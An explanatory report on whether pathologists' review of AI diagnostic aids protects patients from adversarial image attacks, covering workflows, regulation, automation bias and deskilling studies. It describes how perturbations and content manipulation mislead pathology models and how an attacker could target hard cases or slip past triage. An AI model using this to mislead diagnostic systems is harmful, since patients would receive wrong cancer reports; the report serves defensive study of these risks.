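# Pathologist verification of AI diagnostic aids as a safeguard against adversarial inputs

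## How pathologists use image-analysis models, and what an adversarial input is

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. When a doctor takes a sample from a suspicious lump, a pathologist studies thin slices of it, decides whether it contains cancer and, if so, what kind, and signs a report. Surgeons and oncologists plan treatment from that report, so an error in it can lead to the wrong treatment or to no treatment.

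Some laboratories now scan their slides and run image-analysis models on the scans. These programs, trained on large collections of earlier slides, mark areas likely to contain cancer, grade a tumour or estimate how it will behave. Companies sell them mostly for assistive use, in which the model informs a pathologist who makes the diagnosis. In autonomous use, the model's output becomes the result without a pathologist reading that slide. Researchers have shown that someone can alter a digital image so that a model gets it wrong while the picture looks the same as before. An image altered this way is called an adversarial input. How much a pathologist's reading protects the patient in that situation is disputed.

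### From a glass slide to a signed report

When a urologist suspects prostate cancer, they take a needle biopsy, usually 12 to 18 thin cores of tissue. The laboratory fixes the cores in formalin, embeds them in wax, slices them and stains the slices with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain that pathologists read first. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pathologist needs 20 minutes to more than an hour for one such case.

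In most American practices, a pathologist then examines the glass slide under a microscope, without using a model. According to the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026), 26% of 378 practice leaders said in a 2025 survey that their practice scans slides, and about 15% of practices make the primary diagnosis from scans. A scanner produces a whole-slide image, a digital copy of the entire slide that is often gigabytes in size. The pathologist pans and zooms around it on a screen, as on an online map.

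The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a prostate aid called Galen Second Read in January 2025. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), laboratory staff check the scan, and the software then measures how much tissue the image contains and how much of it is blurred. The software calculates a cancer score only if both figures fall within preset ranges. Leica Biosystems (2026), which makes digital pathology equipment, has announced FDA clearance of AI-assisted quality control software.

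Few if any current models process a whole-slide image all at once. Zarella, McClintock and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology* that the images are too large, so developers cut them into small squares called tiles, run the model on each, and combine the results, sometimes thousands of them, into one for the slide. Tile size involves a trade-off, since tiles at low magnification show how glands are arranged, while tiles at high magnification show the detail of single cells. A research tile of 224 by 224 pixels, scanned at a quarter of a micron per pixel, is 0.056 millimetres across, so it would take about 32,000 of them to cover a square centimetre.

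Galen Second Read scores each slide for the likelihood of cancer and compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software flags the slide and draws a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that raised the score. The pathologist gets no further output for slides below the threshold. A pathologist opens each flagged slide, can switch off the heatmap to see the bare tissue, and then accepts the finding and changes the diagnosis, rejects the finding, or orders more tests, such as an extra stain. The diagnosis goes into the laboratory's record system and from there into the signed report.

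In the last step, verification, the pathologist personally examines the slide and accepts or rejects the model's output before signing. This is the safeguard discussed in this report.

Some outputs are easier to verify than others. Paige Prostate, another prostate aid, marks the most suspicious spot on a slide with a crosshair, and a companion module estimates the Gleason score, which grades a prostate tumour by the pattern of its glands. A pathologist can check these outputs by looking at the spot or the glands. Other products make predictions that can't be checked this way. According to HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026), ArteraAI Breast combines slide images with clinical data into a score for the risk that the cancer will spread. Nobody can determine that score by looking at the tissue.

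### Four ways of using the same model

The same algorithm can be used at different points in this sequence. Zarella and colleagues say that a laboratory must validate each use separately, and should test the pathologist working with the model, not the model alone, because pathologists may change how they work once they have it.

In a **second read**, the model checks the slide after the pathologist has reached a diagnosis and flags disagreement. Galen Second Read does this for cases the pathologist has already called benign. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a second read in one stage of Articulate Pro, a study at three National Health Service hospitals in England. Pathologists wrote a full report and locked it in the study's software before opening the output of Paige Prostate. When the report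 and the output differed in ways the protocol specified, the pathologist ordered an extra stain or asked a colleague. This changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 of 386 cases.

In a **concurrent read**, the pathologist sees the model's output while reading the slide. The final stage of Articulate Pro used the same software this way, with results on screen from the start and available on demand. The pathologist doesn't record a final opinion before seeing the output, so it's harder to tell afterwards what they would have concluded alone.

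**Triage** means that the model sorts slides before anyone reads them. It may only set the reading order, putting suspicious biopsies first, or it may determine which slides a person reads at all. PathAI (2026) is developing PathAssist Derm, a tool for skin biopsies, for what the company calls case assessment and "workflow prioritization".

In autonomous use, a laboratory could, for example, let the software release a benign report on every prostate biopsy that scores below the threshold, without a pathologist opening the slides. Strong triage is close to this, and is in effect autonomous for the lowest-ranked slides if nobody ever reads them.

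A model is not necessarily autonomous in this sense just because no person can check its output. The FDA requires a qualified pathologist to have found cancer in the biopsy before a laboratory may use ArteraAI Prostate, and the pathologist then picks the slide with the highest Gleason score for the software to analyse. A pathologist has therefore read the slide, though nobody can confirm the software's prediction by looking at it.

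As of 2026, some hospitals routinely use second and concurrent reading, though adoption is very uneven. At least two of the three Articulate Pro hospitals are adopting the aid long term, but Browning and colleagues write that there are still few examples of successful clinical deployment. In MLO's *Ibex Medical Analytics receives first FDA 510(k) clearance*, the company behind Galen said its prostate, breast and gastric tools were in routine clinical use around the world, without giving a count of laboratories. KLAS Research's *Digital Pathology 2026* reports that AI tools are in ordinary use in parts of the world and that the American market is still taking shape. National rules also differ. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate only as a second read, whereas the English hospitals also used it concurrently.

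PathAssist Derm is still a research product and is not permitted for use in diagnosis. None of the products named here is cleared for autonomous use, and the FDA expressly bars laboratories from using Galen Second Read's outputs "on a standalone basis for diagnosis" or to skip the pathologist's own assessment.

### What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an image that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, define an adversarial attack as a willful modification of the input data by a malicious actor. This intent distinguishes an adversarial input from a bad scan.

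The usual mathematical form treats the alteration as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, as a long list of pixel values, and let y be its correct label, say "tumour". Let f be the model and L its loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change d to the image. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, write the problem in slightly different letters, but it comes to this:

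maximise L( f(x + d), y ) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The formula describes the change, among all those no larger than ε, that makes the model most wrong. The bars around d stand for its size, which can be measured in several ways, including the largest change to any single pixel value, the average change across the picture, and the share of pixels that change at all. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and each may change by at most 2, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

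The definition needs the bound because without it the attacker could replace the image with an unrelated one. With a small ε, x + d still shows the same tissue in the same arrangement, so y remains the correct answer, and any change in the model's output is an error.

Researchers also distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internal parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see them. The change d may be made for one image, or it may be universal, meaning that the same pattern misleads the model when added to many different images.

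### Why a change nobody notices can matter

A model good enough for a hospital can fail on a difference that a person can't see, partly because an image contains so many numbers. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose, to simplify, that a model only added up one small contribution from each number, and that a very faint change to the tile shifted each contribution by one hundred-thousandth. If the shifts go up and down at random, they nearly cancel and the total moves by roughly 0.004. If they all go the same way, the total moves by 1.5, which could easily carry a score across the model's threshold. Real networks are far more complicated than a sum, but they are also more vulnerable to an adversarial change, which points in the direction that most increases the model's error, than to ordinary noise, which points in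 no particular direction.

Models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs because training teaches them to use any pixel pattern that goes along with the right label, whether or not a pathologist would recognise it as a feature of disease. Some of these patterns are very fine textures, which improve accuracy on ordinary images but are easy to disturb without changing any gland or nucleus. Foote and colleagues attributed their results to this, following earlier work outside pathology. They also found that when a change made their model miss a tumour, the map of which pixels had influenced the output shifted away from the tumour cells. A heatmap may therefore go wrong along with the score, since both come from the same model.

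Pathologists rely on shape, size and arrangement. Zarella and colleagues note that pathologists are much less sensitive than models to differences in colour, pixel size and other properties with no diagnostic meaning. This is why people hope that a pathologist and a model will fail on different images, but how far that holds for altered slides has to be tested.

### Perturbation and content manipulation

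An attacker can alter a slide image in two ways. A **perturbation** is a small change to pixel values, often too faint to see, that alters the model's output but not the tissue shown. The formula describes this kind of change. **Content manipulation** changes the visible diagnostic features, for example by painting out a tumour or pasting in one from another patient.

The formula handles content manipulation badly because it assumes that one label y is correct for both the original and the altered image. If someone paints out the tumour, the correct label for the patient is still cancer, but the correct label for the image is now benign. A model that outputs "benign" has therefore classified the image correctly, and a pathologist looking at the same screen would also call it benign. A perturbation leaves the evidence for the right diagnosis visible to the pathologist, but after a competent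 content manipulation that evidence survives only in the glass slide, the wax block or the rest of the patient's record.

In most of the pathology literature, "adversarial" refers to perturbations. A claim that pathologists can or can't detect adversarial images may well be true of one kind of alteration but not another.

### Accidental shifts

A model's input can change without an attack. Foote and colleagues list compression, rescanning, and differences in scanners and staining among the ordinary causes. The laboratories that supplied slides to Saraf and colleagues stained everything by hand, so colour and contrast varied. Saraf and colleagues used only one scanner model, though, and caution that their results may not apply to others. Manufacturers deal with scanner differences partly by restricting which scanners can be used. For example, the FDA cleared Galen Second Read only for images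 from one make of scanner. Developers also try to even out colours before analysis, or train models on deliberately varied images.

The effect occurs even under controlled conditions. In the precision tests that the FDA published for Galen Second Read, the software processed the same 38 benign slides in three runs on one scanner and classified 33, 35 and 33 of them correctly. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that identical pixels always give identical output, so small differences between scans changed the result for at least two slides.

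Accidental shifts happen daily, so pathologists who use these tools already have to deal with unintended wrong outputs. Studies of how they cope are some evidence of how they would cope with deliberate ones, but the evidence is imperfect because an attacker can choose which patients to target and seek out the model's weakest point. The quality checks described earlier are also designed to catch accidental problems. A perturbed scan can be sharp and show plenty of tissue, so there is little reason to expect a blur detector to stop it.

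### Measuring what goes wrong

Three measures recur in the research, and small numbers are enough to explain them.

**Sensitivity** is the share of diseased slides that a reader or model calls diseased. In the test by Saraf and colleagues, the model flagged all 109 malignant slides, a sensitivity of 100%. **Specificity** is the share of healthy slides called healthy, which was 38 of 41 in this test, or about 93%.

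**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased slide a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased slides score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the diseased slide scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. An attack can push the AUROC below 0.5, which means the model tends to score healthy slides higher than diseased ones.

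**Attack success rate** is the share of attacked images for which the alteration makes the model give the wrong output. If an attacker alters 20 tiles and the model's label changes on 5, the rate is 25%. Researchers usually count tiles, and one changed label among thousands of tiles may not change the slide's result, so a high rate on tiles doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of wrong slide results.

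Sensitivity can describe a model, a pathologist, or a pathologist with a model, and the third is the one that matters in assistive use. In a study that the manufacturer, Ibex Medical Analytics, reported to the FDA in support of Galen Second Read, 12 pathologists working alone identified 1,074 of 1,187 malignant readings, or 90.5%. With the software they identified 1,115, or 93.9%, but they also called slightly more benign slides malignant. Attack success rate describes only the model's output, not the report the pathologist signs.

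When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, it identified false negative and false positive results as a risk and listed the product's use as an adjunct to a pathologist among the measures that reduce it. The FDA was considering ordinary errors. For altered images, the question is whether the patient still gets the right diagnosis when the image causes the model to make an error.

Suppose an attack makes a model miss the cancer on 80 of 100 malignant slides. In autonomous use, 80 patients get a wrong report. In assistive use, pathologists who read every slide as carefully as they would alone should miss only the ten or so cancers they would have missed without the model, based on the unaided figure in the Galen study. Pathologists who always accept the model's reading will miss 80. The dispute over verification is about where the real number falls between ten and 80, and what affects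 it.

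## The case for the pathologist's check as a safeguard

The argument for relying on the pathologist starts from the fact that a perturbation leaves the tissue unchanged, so a pathologist who reads the slide can still find a tumour whatever the model's output. As a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

- A perturbation changes the model's output and leaves the visible tissue as it was.
- The pathologist reads that tissue and forms an opinion of it.
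- A wrong output therefore conflicts with something the pathologist can see.
- The pathologist has the authority to overrule the output, and can turn to other evidence in case of doubt.
- Wrong outputs from perturbed images should therefore reach the signed report rarely, perhaps no more often than the pathologist's own mistakes.

The argument doesn't extend to content manipulation.

### Why a wrong output should stand out

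Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) made this argument for radiology in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, a paper about mammograms. They wrote that an attack with invisible noise "may be easy for a domain expert to catch", because the wrong output doesn't match the features on which the diagnosis depends. Radiologists look at these images every day, so the check is already part of their work. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this reasoning. Their experiment dealt with the harder case, mammograms in which software had inserted or removed a cancer.

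This reasoning applies best to pathology when the model gives a false positive. If a perturbation makes a prostate aid flag a benign core, the software marks the suspicious spot, and the pathologist examines it and finds ordinary glands. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review article, notes that a pathologist can judge whether the tissue highlighted on a heatmap fits the prediction. It adds that highlighted tissue folds, debris or empty background suggest the model is responding to something irrelevant, but that such maps show only part of how a model reaches its output.

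A false all-clear is harder to catch, because the software doesn't mark any tissue to check. The pathologist has to find the cancer as they would without a model. Evidence from ordinary errors is encouraging but limited. In the study *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, three of the cancers the model missed were high-grade, one of grade 4 and two of grade 5 on a five-step scale. Two pathologists reassessed those slides and agreed with the original reports. The researchers described the invasive growth as "readily apparent" and thought it highly unlikely that anyone would miss these cancers in practice. But aggressive cancers like these are usually easier to recognise than a few small malignant glands in one core, and an attacker could pick a patient whose cancer is hard to find even without interference.

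Some attacks would produce outputs so odd that the pathologist would suspect the software. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, designed one fixed noise pattern that disrupts many pathology foundation models. These are large models trained on many slides, and developers reuse the image features they extract for many diagnostic tasks. The pattern causes errors across several tissue types rather than pushing a model towards one chosen wrong answer. A pathologist who saw fat labelled as lymphocytes on one slide after another would probably report a fault, which would protect later patients too. An attacker who wanted a single plausible mistake about a single patient would avoid such obvious errors.

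### Evidence outside the altered image

Pathologists can check an image against other evidence. Zhou and colleagues argued that if an attacker swapped a patient's image for an entirely different one, clinical notes, previous diagnoses and earlier images could alert the person reading it. Pathologists also have the glass slide and the wax block. Both stay in the laboratory, and altering a file doesn't change them. A pathologist who doubts a scan can put the slide under a microscope, ask for a new scan, or order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour particular proteins in a fresh slice from the block.

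A patient's other slides can also reveal a cancer that the model misses on one. The three missed high-grade cancers came from a study that tested its model on individual slides. Laboratories usually assess several slides per prostate, which, according to the study, makes it less likely that a cancer goes unnoticed altogether. If an attacker perturbs every scan in the case, the model may fail on all of them, but the pathologist can still examine every core.

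A false alarm may then mean a short delay for the patient and an extra stain for the laboratory. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* reports that pathologists in one study regarded the model's false alarms as useful warnings because they drew attention to areas worth staining. Articulate Pro built this response into its protocol.

This evidence helps only if someone has a reason to look for it. If the pathologist overlooks a small cancer and the AI labels the perturbed scan benign, there is no disagreement to prompt further tests.

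### The same attack when nobody reads the slide

None of these steps takes place when a model is used autonomously. Wang and colleagues' pattern cut one model's accuracy at classifying small tissue tiles from 97% to 12%, and a laboratory that released such outputs without review would send the errors to surgeons and oncologists. Wang and colleagues write that such attacks put patients at risk "especially without human experts in the loop". They expect that when a pathologist does read the slide, the conflict between the corrupted output and the pathologist's own assessment will serve as "the ultimate safeguard". They took their measurements on models, so this is a prediction about how pathologists will behave.

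Some systems are already partly autonomous, at least in research. *Human involvement in AI-driven digital pathology pathways* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes Project DELTA, a British project on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a small sponge on a string, which collects cells as a nurse or doctor pulls it back up, and a model sorts the stained samples into eight priority groups. Pathologists review only the equivocal samples, about a third in the research group. The developers chose this design because full automation did worse than experienced pathologists. The model's result stands for the other two thirds, so a perturbation that moved a sample from "equivocal" to "clearly negative" would also prevent the review that might have caught the error.

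A pathologist's check can reduce the harm from an attack even if it is unreliable. In the earlier example, an attack makes a model miss 80 of 100 cancers. If pathologists accept half of those 80 wrong outputs without a proper look, and read the other 40 slides as well as they would alone, missing about one in ten, they would miss about 44 cancers. That would spare about 36 patients the wrong report they would have received from an autonomous model. But without a model, the same pathologists would have missed only about eight of the 80, so the attack still does a great deal of harm despite the check.

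The case is strongest when the software is used for a second read. An attacker who hides a cancer from the model can take away its help but can't undo a correct diagnosis the pathologist has already made. In the Galen study, pathologists identified 41 more malignant readings with the software than alone, or about 3.5% of the total, so an attack that stopped it from flagging any slide would have removed that gain. This holds only if pathologists read as carefully the first time as they would without a second read to follow.

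### Who takes this view

Professional bodies in pathology hold the same view of the pathologist's role, though they write about AI errors in general rather than attacks. The College of American Pathologists' *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February, says, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." The College considers a physician's review and approval necessary because a diagnosis combines the slide with laboratory results, the patient's history and other clinical data.

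According to the same statement, developers deliberately make commercial pathology tools cautious, so that they flag anything that might be relevant, and the College warns of overdiagnosis if pathologists accept those flags uncritically. Pathologists who use the tools therefore get regular practice in rejecting outputs, but nearly all of it consists of dismissing false alarms. This teaches them to doubt flags, but does little to prepare them for an attacker who hides a cancer by making the flag disappear.

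In Britain, the Royal College of Pathologists' *Position statement on Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is a little more tentative. It describes the pathologist as a "human in the loop" who interprets and combines the outputs of AI tools, and says that successful use "in the short term" may involve this arrangement. The College later stated that AI "does not replace clinical expertise" (Royal College of Pathologists, 2026). Review articles take a similar view. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, for example, describes human-in-the-loop workflows as a way to support second reading while the pathologist keeps final responsibility for the diagnosis.

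These organisations represent pathologists, who have an interest in remaining necessary, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The field isn't unanimous either. The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation statement for the validation, implementation and clinical application of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers frameworks for deciding when AI may "replace or augment" existing methods, including in cancer diagnosis.

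### Rules and product labels

Regulators have made the pathologist's check a condition of sale. In the United States, the FDA does this through limits on individual products, such as Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read and ArteraAI Prostate. In all three cases, the FDA relies on someone having looked at the tissue, but that person can compare the output with what they saw only for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read.

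Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which makers of pathology tools don't have to follow yet, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The person in charge must be able to disregard or override an output. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, which suggests that a human presence was not considered enough by itself.

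It was unclear whether the high-risk rules covered medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples from the body), which already have their own EU regulations, until a political agreement in May 2026 settled that they do, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amended Act delays the high-risk obligations for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. The amendment also limits some of the Act's requirements where the device regulations protect patients at least as well. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission has until 2 August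 2027 to work out the details.

A private laboratory could therefore buy a prostate aid in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. During that time, protection would come from device law, the manufacturer's instructions and the pathologist's professional duties.

Data protection law is another reason to keep a person involved. Redrup Hill and colleagues explain that the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation require extra safeguards, such as human review, for legally significant decisions made solely by automated methods. The people they consulted weren't sure when a pathology report counts as such a decision.

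### Who answers for a wrong report

The pathologist who signs a report generally answers for it, and supporters of the check see this as a reason to expect careful reading. The College of American Pathologists holds that AI systems can't be responsible for decisions in patient care. In October 2021, Redrup Hill and colleagues held workshops with pathologists, software developers, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives. One participant said that if there were an error with existing image-analysis systems, the pathologist "wouldn't be able to escape liability". This is one unnamed person's opinion, not a court ruling, but nobody in the published discussion suggests that a pathologist who signs a report could pass the blame to the software.

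If an adversarial perturbation caused the AI to miss a tumour, the pathologist who also missed it would probably have a weak legal defence, because the tumour was on the screen to be seen. This gives pathologists a strong motive to examine the image themselves, although it doesn't make a tiny focus of cancer easier to spot.

It is much less clear how developers, hospitals and insurers would share the cost. Redrup Hill and colleagues found little guidance on what should happen when AI has made part of a medical decision, and participants wondered whether insurers would cover results that a machine had partly reported. The report suggests that developers consider insurance or compensation for patients. Without such arrangements, a pathologist could take the blame for an error that an attacker caused and that the manufacturer was better placed to prevent.

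### What assistance adds

If the pathologist's check makes models safe enough to use despite the risk of attacks, patients keep the models' benefits. In the Galen study, the software reduced missed malignant readings by more than a third. In Articulate Pro, the second read changed the diagnosis or grade in about one case in 18.

Improvements of this kind are weaker evidence for verification than they appear. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* notes that several studies found pathologists more accurate and more consistent with AI, but that most didn't examine whether pathologists kept their independent judgement when the model was wrong. A pathologist who finds 90 of 100 cancers alone could find 97 by copying a model that finds 97, but would then provide no protection against an attack on the model. A colleague who weighs every output against the tissue might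 also find 97. Reporting only the improvement would hide the difference between these two pathologists, who would perform very differently on a perturbed slide.

### The premises that need testing

The most obvious gap is whether pathologists really form their own opinion with an AI output on the screen. The review that reported false alarms as useful warnings also cites a small study in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* lists automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill among the risks of the human-in-the-loop workflow it recommends.

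It is also unclear how much of each slide pathologists will keep reading. The safeguard relies on them continuing a search that many people hope the software will take over. One participant in the British workshops called screening the whole slide "fundamental practice in pathology" and thought pathologists would find it hard to look only at the areas that a model flags. But the pathologists and developers there also expected that less time would be spent on each slide in future. The Royal College of Pathologists lists searching lymph nodes for cancer among the repetitive tasks from which AI could free its members.

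The claim that a perturbation leaves the tissue looking the same also needs checking with pathologists, because Wang and colleagues found that larger changes to the pixels did more damage to the models but were easier to see. A visible change might make the pathologist suspicious, or it might be mistaken for poor staining or a bad scan.

Finally, the argument holds only for outputs that a pathologist can compare with the slide. For example, a perturbation could turn a high ArteraAI Breast risk score into a low one without contradicting anything the pathologist sees.

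## The case against relying on the pathologist's check

Critics of this safeguard accept that a perturbation leaves the tumour visible on the screen, but doubt that the pathologist will look for it carefully enough. They argue that the check protects only if the pathologist forms an independent opinion, and that a pathologist who has seen the model's output no longer does. People are also bad at noticing rare failures in a system that is usually right, and they get worse at it as they come to rely on the system. By then the check may do little except shift the blame for errors to the pathologist. Some critics conclude that a model that outperforms the people checking it should work alone.

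Most of the evidence comes from aviation, industrial control, radiology and endoscopy, and part of the disagreement is over how far it applies to reading slides.

### Why seeing the output matters

When an attack makes a model miss a cancer, the patient gets a wrong report only if the pathologist misses it too. The chance of a wrong report is therefore:

P(model misses) × P(pathologist misses, given that the model missed)

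Verification can affect only the second factor. If pathologists ignored the output completely, that factor would equal their ordinary miss rate, about one in ten in the Galen study. Critics expect the factor to be higher in practice, because seeing an output changes how people search and judge. A suggested grade can cause anchoring, in which a first number or suggestion pulls a later estimate toward it. A slide without a flag can encourage the pathologist to move on. Following a wrong output is called a commission error, and missing something because the system did not flag it is called an omission error.

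Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

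An eye-tracking study in the same review comes closer to an attack that hides a tumour. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A patient whose cancer is hidden from the AI could therefore be safer at a hospital that doesn't use it.

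Sánchez treats both results as evidence that readers are susceptible, not as estimates of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers set the error rate far higher than it is in clinical use. It isn't obvious which way this distorts the results, since readers who see many errors also have more reason to become suspicious.

Defenders can answer that the order of events matters more than the presence of a model, since in a second read the pathologist makes a first diagnosis before seeing the model's output. They can add that clinicians also defer to people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Pathologists already work with colleagues' opinions and referring doctors' notes, and this doesn't make their own reading worthless.

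The largest trial also gives defenders of the check some support. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). If the software had badly impaired the readers' judgement, more missed cancers should have appeared later.

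But the software in MASAI was working normally. Diagnostic aids improve results by changing readers' judgments, and the same influence does harm when the output is wrong. Readers can avoid this harm only if they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which on a perturbed slide they can do only by examining the tissue.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

The next objection is that people are poor at monitoring automation. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about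 half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pathologists could likewise sign reports without properly checking the AI's output.

She also pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is working properly. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. A laboratory does something similar when it buys a model to find cancers that pathologists overlook and then relies on pathologists to find the cancers that the model overlooks. The problem is less serious for adversarial perturbations than for ordinary errors, because an attack can make a model miss a tumour that any pathologist would recognise.

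Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later experiments on complacency, the insufficient monitoring of an automated system. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A pathologist with a full day's cases and a model that has been right all month works under much the same conditions.

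Even without automation, people who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. To test whether experts are also affected, researchers showed photographs of cells to cytologists, who screen cervical samples, in Boston and South Wales. In one condition half the images were abnormal, and in the other only 2% or 5% were. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal images when they were common and 30% when they were rare. The South Wales group, working with different images, missed 27% and 42%. Earlier laboratory work with non-experts had shown that the effect doesn't come from declining vigilance or unfamiliar targets.

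When a model flags suspicious slides, the prevalence of cancer among the remaining slides can become very low. In the test by Saraf and colleagues, none of the 38 slides that the model left unflagged contained cancer. A pathologist who worked with such a model for a year would learn, correctly, that unflagged slides are almost always benign. An attack that hides a tumour puts it among those slides, where the pathologist least expects it. Tampering may be even rarer. If someone altered one slide in 10,000, a pathologist who read 50 slides a day would see an altered slide about once in 200 working days.

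The cytologists' experiment varied how rare disease was. Critics apply its result to rare machine errors, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test that.

Defenders reply that the plant operator in Bainbridge's account looks for faults in the machine, while a pathologist looks for disease in the tissue and would do so even if the model didn't exist. Bainbridge's paper supports this distinction. She noted that operators who control a process by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they are using, and she described monitoring as a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". A pathologist who reads every slide in full is in control in this sense. Cancer is also much more common in prostate biopsies than in cervical screening, so the pathologist's search succeeds more often.

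A pathologist who reads every case in full before considering the model's output will spend more time per case. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In MASAI, reading workload fell by 44%, and a hospital that buys a model for savings like that can't also expect people to read as much as before.

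### Growing reliance and fading skill

Even a pathologist who looks at every slide needs the skill to recognise what is there. Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve the less often people need it, and they acquire it only by using it and finding out whether they were right. She thought the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Better automation gives people less practice, so she suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

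The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight such growths. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

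Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. A journal commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Critics have questioned whether the software caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study did not randomise doctors or patients, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends over time as other possible explanations. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

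A later Norwegian trial provides contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after using the software differed significantly from its rate before.

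This trial was prospective and compared each doctor with themselves, which makes it stronger than the Polish study in some respects, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

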